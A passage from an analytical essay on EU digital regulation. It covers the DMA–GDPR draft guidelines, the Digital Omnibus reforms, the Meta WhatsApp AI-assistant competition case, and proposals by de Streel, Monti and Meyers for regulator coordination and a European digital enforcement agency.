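De Streel and Monti think the larger problem is that the draft lists many things a gatekeeper "should" do without making clear whether a gatekeeper that does them complies, with which of the two laws, or whether one that doesn't risks a fine. They want regulators to specify which steps create a safe harbour and which are optional. Each step would need a clear legal basis and would have to be proportionate. They also suggest that the Commission could approve a process for sharing data with business users and presume that gatekeepers using it comply with the DMA.

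A safe harbour would help companies plan and could speed up compliance. But the draft leaves interpretation of the DMA to the Commission and of the GDPR to the EDPB, so approval under one law would not establish compliance with the other, and courts could still disagree with both bodies. A gatekeeper with an approved screen might also stop trying to improve it. Regulators could reduce that risk by approving only designs that have passed user testing and by reviewing them regularly, which would fit de Streel and Monti's other demand.

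The consultation on the draft closed in December 2025 and drew more than 100 responses. In March 2026, the European Commission reported broad support and said it expected to adopt the final version in the last quarter of the year (*Commission and EDPB publish contributions*, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed in May that it would come by the end of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026). In early December 2026, the draft still appeared to be the only public version, so gatekeepers could not yet know which of the disputed suggestions the final version would keep. Wilson Sonsini's *Connecting Competition and Privacy* (2025) advises them to compare their practices with the draft in the meantime.

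The draft does not explicitly list AI training among the purposes that need separate consent. Taylor Wessing's *DMA and GDPR alignment* argues that training could count as "service development", which the draft does list. On that reading, the search company would need specific consent before it combined search and email data to train its model. A general request to "improve our services" might be too vague, since users must be able to tell what they are agreeing to. The EDPB and the Commission's AI Office are preparing separate guidelines on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together, according to the EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting*.

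### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission's November 2025 proposal on data, the part of the Digital Omnibus that has not yet become law, would not amend the DMA. De Streel and Monti identify two of its changes to the GDPR that could still affect gatekeepers.

The first is a narrower definition of personal data. Information would count as personal for a company only if that company could realistically work out whom it describes. De Streel and Monti think this might make it easier to share search data under Article 6(11). A rival that receives searches without names or account details may have no realistic way to identify anyone, while the gatekeeper, which holds the accounts, often could. The change would therefore help most if regulators judged the data from the rival's position, but de Streel and Monti do not address whose position regulators should use.

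The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU institutions' own data use, objected in a joint opinion in February 2026. They argued that the definition went further than *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on when data count as personal. De Streel and Monti call this criticism unfair. They reply that lawmakers may change the GDPR whatever the Court has said about its current wording, and that the proposal arguably just clarifies a complicated judgment.

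De Streel and Monti's first reply is right about the power to legislate, although the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects personal data, still limits what lawmakers can do. But it does not show that the change is a good idea. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, warned that the proposal "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". He was objecting to its effect on people as well as to its reading of a judgment. The second reply would answer his objection if it were correct, but de Streel and Monti call it only arguable.

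The member states sided with the data protection authorities. A Council draft dated 20 February 2026, five days before de Streel and Monti's paper came out, removed the new definition (IAPP, *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, 2026). The Council announced its agreed position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position keeps the current definition and adds standards for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. In June, Barczentewicz had argued in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the Council was cutting the legal text and leaving more to regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

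The second change concerns sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. The GDPR bans using such data unless an exception applies, and the Commission proposed a new exception for developing and operating AI. De Streel and Monti say only that this exception may become relevant if the DMA extends to services that use AI. The Council's version would allow sensitive data to be used to train AI under added safeguards.

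The Council also wants to make it easier to use ordinary personal data for AI. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), describes the new article as a near-automatic finding that AI companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data. Its founder, Max Schrems, says Google, Meta and Microsoft could use everything they have collected "with almost no limits". White's milder account mentions safeguards as well as clarifications of the legal ground.

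Even on noyb's reading of the Omnibus, Article 5(2) of the DMA would still prevent gatekeepers from relying on legitimate interests to combine data across services. The new exception for sensitive data would not remove this restriction, because a company that uses such data needs an ordinary legal ground as well as an exception. The search company would therefore still need consent to train its model on search and email data together. Noyb's concern is stronger for gatekeepers that use data from a single service and for AI companies that are not gatekeepers.

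None of these changes was law in early December 2026. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position, and the final negotiations could not start until it did. Its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and related electronic privacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). The narrower definition could return if Parliament supports it and the Council gives way.

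## Coordinating regulators and reforming the system

In March 2025 Meta built its AI assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. In July the Italian Competition Authority (AGCM) began investigating whether Meta was using its strength in messaging to impose the assistant on users. In October Meta changed the terms on which businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp to ban other companies' general-purpose AI assistants, with full effect from 15 January 2026.

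The AGCM added the ban to its case in November. On 4 December the Commission opened its own case, covering the whole European Economic Area except Italy. Both authorities relied on the EU treaty rule against abuse of a dominant position, not on the DMA, whose coverage of AI assistants is uncertain.

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, acted first, ordering Meta on 24 December to suspend the new terms during the investigation (*Meta AI*, 2025). According to De Streel and Monti, the AGCM reasoned that users who get used to Meta's chatbot are unlikely to switch later, and that Meta can use their queries to improve the chatbot while rivals cannot.

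In March 2026 Meta let rivals back in for a fee. The European Commission provisionally found that the fee had the same effect as the ban, according to its *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures to reverse*. In April the Commission extended its case to Italy. The AGCM then closed the Italian case because it no longer had the power to apply the treaty rule to this conduct, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta*.

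On 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access to WhatsApp on the old terms, according to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta called it "regulatory overreach" at the expense of the European companies that pay for the same service, according to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. In the full decision, published in October, the Commission rejects Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out, as MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports. In early December 2026 the appeal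 and the main investigation both appeared to be still open.

In February, while both authorities were still investigating, De Streel and Monti argued that the duplication was inefficient because two agencies had to agree on a remedy that one could have designed alone. When a company behaves the same way across the EU, they want the Commission to take the case, so that the company faces one approach and users everywhere benefit. The Commission took roughly this course in April.

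Italy issued its order three weeks before the ban took full effect, and the Commission issued its own almost five months after it. If the Commission alone had been able to act, Italian users might also have waited until June. The case therefore supports having a single final decision better than it supports having a single authority for urgent orders.

### What the courts require

The Commission could take over easily because both authorities were applying the same rule. Under EU competition procedure, a national authority loses its power to apply that rule to a case once the Commission opens proceedings. No similar general rule applies across different laws, so a competition authority and a data protection authority can both pursue the same conduct. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice limit how they can do so.

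*bpost* (2022) concerned the rule against punishing someone twice for the same conduct (*ne bis in idem*). Belgium's postal regulator had fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over its discounts, and the competition authority later fined it €37.4 million over the same pricing system. The Court accepted that a second case can be lawful if it serves a different aim, clear rules let the company foresee that it could face both cases, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the total penalty fits the seriousness of the conduct.

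Germany's competition authority found that Meta had abused its dominance, partly by handling data in breach of the GDPR. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice allowed a competition authority to consider the GDPR but required it to cooperate with the data protection authorities. It must check whether they have already ruled on the conduct, avoid contradicting any such ruling, and consult them when in doubt. If they do not object within a reasonable time, it can continue its investigation.

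De Streel and Monti see a clear route, mainly through dialogue, for regulators who want their decisions to survive in court. They find one passage in the draft DMA and GDPR guidelines odd because it seems to treat consultation as optional. Dialogue does not guarantee agreement, though. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* requires a competition authority to consult but gives no formula for weighing privacy against competition. *bpost* protects companies from excessive punishment, but an order to redesign a product may not count as punishment.

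### Coordination between existing regulators

De Streel and Monti's most modest proposal needs no new law. If a national authority extends a DMA duty to another service, the company should be able to reuse the solution it built for the DMA. There is a precedent in Germany, where Google promised the Bundeskartellamt that it would apply the consent rules in Article 5(2) of the DMA to Google services the DMA does not cover. Because the Bundeskartellamt worked closely with the Commission, Google could take the same approach to both sets of duties.

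Reuse saves the company work and leaves users with fewer kinds of screen to learn. But it also spreads any flaw in the first design to every service that copies it. De Streel and Monti's complaint about Google's untested consent screens in Italy is a reason to test a design before extending it to other services.

Their next proposal does need legislation. De Streel and Monti suggest a future omnibus law that would let regulators exchange confidential information and set up a secretariat to support their cooperation. Many regulators already have a duty to cooperate, but limits on sharing evidence make this harder. Article 36 of the DMA, for instance, generally limits the use of information the Commission collects under the DMA to that law's purposes. Companies could fairly object if a document they supplied for one purpose became evidence in an unrelated case, so a law that allows sharing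 would also need rules on how regulators can later use the information. In their June CERRE paper, Meyers and de Streel add that lawmakers could require regulators to consult each other before they start enforcement action.

The DMA High-Level Group is the nearest thing the EU has to a common forum. It brings together the European networks for competition, consumer protection, data protection, telecommunications and media, and it has subgroups on data, messaging interoperability and AI. Meyers and de Streel find several faults with it:

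- It deals only with the DMA, and only with general policy, so it could not have discussed a remedy for WhatsApp.
- The Commission largely controls the agenda, and the members do not take part on an equal footing.
- Outsiders see little of its work and have little say in it.
- It has no cybersecurity members, although several DMA duties affect security.

Meyers and de Streel would extend the group to all EU digital laws, add cybersecurity authorities and let it discuss individual cases. Only the regulators concerned with an issue would need to attend. This would fill gaps, but the group would still only advise. If its privacy and competition regulators disagreed about a case, each could still decide alone under its own law. Members could discuss cases only if they had the power to share confidential information, so the two reforms would have to be made together.

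### The Digital Clearinghouse and the rank of data protection

In January 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) proposed a broader forum, the Digital Clearinghouse 2.0, to succeed an informal network it had started earlier. The forum would identify cases where several regulators have powers and where they need joint guidance. It would also supply tools such as model cooperation agreements and templates for joint information requests, and advise lawmakers on the legal changes that cooperation requires.

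De Streel and Monti support the aim but object that regulators are short of staff and that another network could take people away from enforcement. They also think the EDPS treats the GDPR as the centre of digital law, and they doubt that data protection should dominate other rights and interests. They would build the network on the premises that good aims conflict and that regulators must learn from the effects of their rules. They warn that a regulator who declares data protection supreme will end up compromising it anyway to accommodate business models and economic growth.

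The EDPS's position has some legal support. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data in a separate article, and the DMA applies without prejudice to the GDPR. But the Charter also protects the freedom to run a business, and the GDPR's recitals state that data protection is not an absolute right. A regulator must therefore apply the GDPR in full, but it need not decide every open trade-off in favour of privacy.

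The dispute also matters less for the forum's daily work than for its guidance. Templates and early warnings would be useful whichever right ranks higher, while joint guidance would require the members to take a position. None of the four tasks would let a data protection authority overrule anyone else. A rotating chair and a secretariat independent of the EDPS would partly address the objection.

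### A European Digital Enforcement Agency

De Streel's most radical proposal is a new EU agency. A group led by the commissioner Martin Bangemann recommended something similar in 1994, and Enrico Letta revived the idea in his 2024 report on the single market. De Streel has developed it with Monti since 2022 and more recently with Meyers.

In the June 2026 version, the agency could take over the Commission's direct enforcement powers under the DMA, the DSA and the AI Act. It could also take over the enforcement powers that networks of national regulators hold over companies active across the EU. Meyers and de Streel would create it by merging the European Board for Digital Services with BEREC, the network of telecommunications regulators.

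| Body | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Executive board | A few full-time members whom the member states appoint and the European Parliament confirms | Run the agency, with extensive powers |
| Management board | Heads of the national digital regulators, acting in a personal capacity | Take part in key decisions |
| Stakeholders' committee | Regulated companies, competitors, business users and consumers | Give outside views |
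| Board of Appeal | Not specified | Review decisions before they go to the EU courts |
| National digital regulators | Successors to the DSA's digital services coordinators and the telecommunications regulators | Check that companies follow the agency's decisions, handle complaints, settle disputes and supervise smaller firms |

The model is banking supervision, where the European Central Bank supervises the largest eurozone banks through joint teams with national supervisors, who remain responsible for smaller banks. Meyers and de Streel admit that supervision there still differs between countries and that the system needs enough transparency to stay accountable.

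Meyers and de Streel want enforcement to be independent as well as consistent. EU law often requires national regulators to be independent of politics but does not require the same of the Commission when it regulates. The Commission answers to the European Parliament, bargains with national governments over new laws and conducts much of the EU's external policy. Meyers and de Streel fear that foreign governments will treat enforcement as negotiable. In *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), they suggest ways to separate these roles. The Commission could assign them to separate internal teams, or the EU could split the Commission into a political executive, a regulator and an agency for the internal market. They acknowledge that a split would take time and could make policies harder to coordinate.

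The agency's scope is unsettled. In February, de Streel and Monti imagined an agency in charge of the DMA, competition law and consumer law. The June paper lists the DMA, the DSA and the AI Act as examples and does not mention competition law, so a case like the WhatsApp one might stay with the Commission. Neither version clearly transfers GDPR enforcement from the national authorities. Unless the agency took it over, conflicts between the DMA and the GDPR would still involve separate institutions.

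### Whether the treaties allow it

Meyers and de Streel think the EU could create the agency without changing its treaties. The obstacle has long been *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment that stops EU institutions from giving broad discretion to outside bodies. But in 2014 the Court of Justice upheld the power of ESMA, the EU's financial markets agency, to restrict short selling. In *Banco Popular* in 2024, the Court confirmed that an agency may receive executive powers if the law defines them precisely and courts can review their use.

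These judgments show that an agency can have real powers, but *Banco Popular* is a less helpful precedent than Meyers and de Streel suggest. It concerned the Single Resolution Board, the agency that deals with failing banks. The Court held that investors should have challenged the Commission's approval of the Board's plan, because only that approval gave the plan legal force. The law had reserved the discretionary part of the decision for the Commission and the Council. A digital agency might have to send its most contested decisions to the Commission for approval, which would again expose them to political influence.

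The banking model does not solve this problem either. The treaties establish the ECB and expressly allow the EU to give it supervisory tasks, but contain no such provision for a digital regulator. The agency's legal authority would be secure when it checked whether a company had met a specific duty, such as letting users install a rival app store, but less secure when it decided how much privacy to give up for more competition.

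### The case for several regulators

De Streel and Monti recognise that national regulators can find problems that EU law does not address. The Bundeskartellamt, for example, used Section 19a of Germany's competition act to stop Meta from tying its virtual reality glasses to Facebook accounts. The DMA does not prohibit such tying. If a national remedy like this works, the EU can copy it.

The drawback of national remedies is that a company may change its product in one country only, so users elsewhere gain nothing. De Streel and Monti think an EU-wide remedy would have attracted more investment in compatible devices. They see a trade-off between a single workable set of rules and room for experiment, and they doubt that lawmakers have ever discussed it. They suggest it may be a mistake to let national authorities always impose stricter rules. De Streel and Meyers are more open to variety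 elsewhere, and value a system in which countries approve products in different ways and accept each other's approvals.

A sensible compromise would let national authorities act first for a limited time, after which the Commission or the agency would have to extend the measure across the EU, replace it or end it. De Streel and his co-authors do not propose this, but it would keep what Italy contributed to the WhatsApp case and lead to a single decision.

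Political accountability is harder to reconcile with the agency. Meyers and de Streel accept that enforcement always involves policy choices, and they want elected politicians to be able to set broad priorities without interfering in individual cases. They also say the agency should not make high-level trade-offs between policies. But lawmakers leave many of those trade-offs open, and someone must settle them when a case arrives. For example, the agency could hardly rule on the search engine's list of trusted health sources without deciding how much competition to give up for safety. The proposal therefore depends on better legislation, because the agency becomes more political as the law leaves more of these decisions to it.

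### Why lawmakers leave tensions unresolved

Meyers and de Streel trace the problem to incentives. Passing a law is one of the few achievements that members of the European Parliament can show voters in the short term. Because a conflict between two aims can hold up a law, negotiators may gloss over the conflict or leave it to be resolved through guidelines and enforcement. Governments sometimes settle a disagreement by letting each country add its own rules. Meyers and de Streel think the Commission has become less willing to insist on good drafting as it has become more political.

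Impact assessments, the Commission's studies of what a proposed law would do, should reveal these conflicts early. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's quality-control body, has recently rejected about a third of assessments on first review. Parliament and the Council then often make large amendments without assessing the effects, and late compromises can create unexamined tensions. Meyers and de Streel back Mario Draghi's proposal to update the assessment just before final adoption. They would also publish draft assessments for comment before the Board reviews them, since companies and other outsiders often have better data than officials.

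The three institutions agreed in 2016 that each should assess its own substantial amendments, so another promise may change little. Meyers and de Streel want the Commission to withdraw proposals more readily if amendments create unresolved conflicts. The threat would influence negotiators, but the Commission also wants its laws to pass. They also suggest an innovation prize for members of Parliament, which seems unlikely to outweigh the rewards of passing a law. A rule delaying the final vote until an updated assessment is public would put more pressure on negotiators, although it would slow urgent laws.

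### Reviewing the laws together

Meyers and de Streel give three reasons why existing reviews miss problems that arise between laws. The Commission evaluates laws it proposed, most reviews cover one law at a time, and broader reviews have no regular schedule. They think that in its 2020 and 2024 evaluations of the GDPR, the Commission played down the law's harm to innovation, especially at small technology firms.

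Their remedy is a regular, independent review of all the digital laws together. The European Court of Auditors or a stronger Regulatory Scrutiny Board could do it. The Court looks like the better choice, because the Board relies on the Commission for its secretariat and some of its members return to Commission jobs afterwards. The Court is independent and already examines some policies, including the EU's ambitions in AI, as well as spending, but it would need more experts in digital markets.

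The Commission has taken up de Streel's milder ideas. In its April 2026 review of the DMA, it promised to explore closer cooperation between regulators with the High-Level Group and to develop a framework for measuring the law's effects. De Streel welcomed both as in line with CERRE's recommendations. The review contains no promise of the independent evaluator he wanted. Meanwhile, the Digital Omnibus on AI has concentrated more enforcement in the Commission, which makes enforcement more consistent but does not give it the independence he also seeks.

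As of June 2026, the Commission was also carrying out a "digital fitness check", a study of gaps, overlaps and inconsistencies across the digital laws and of how their regulators cooperate. Meyers and de Streel expected the Commission to proceed very cautiously, because many members of Parliament already feared that the narrower omnibus proposals would weaken EU standards. The check examines the laws together, as Meyers and de Streel recommend, but the Commission is again reviewing its own work.
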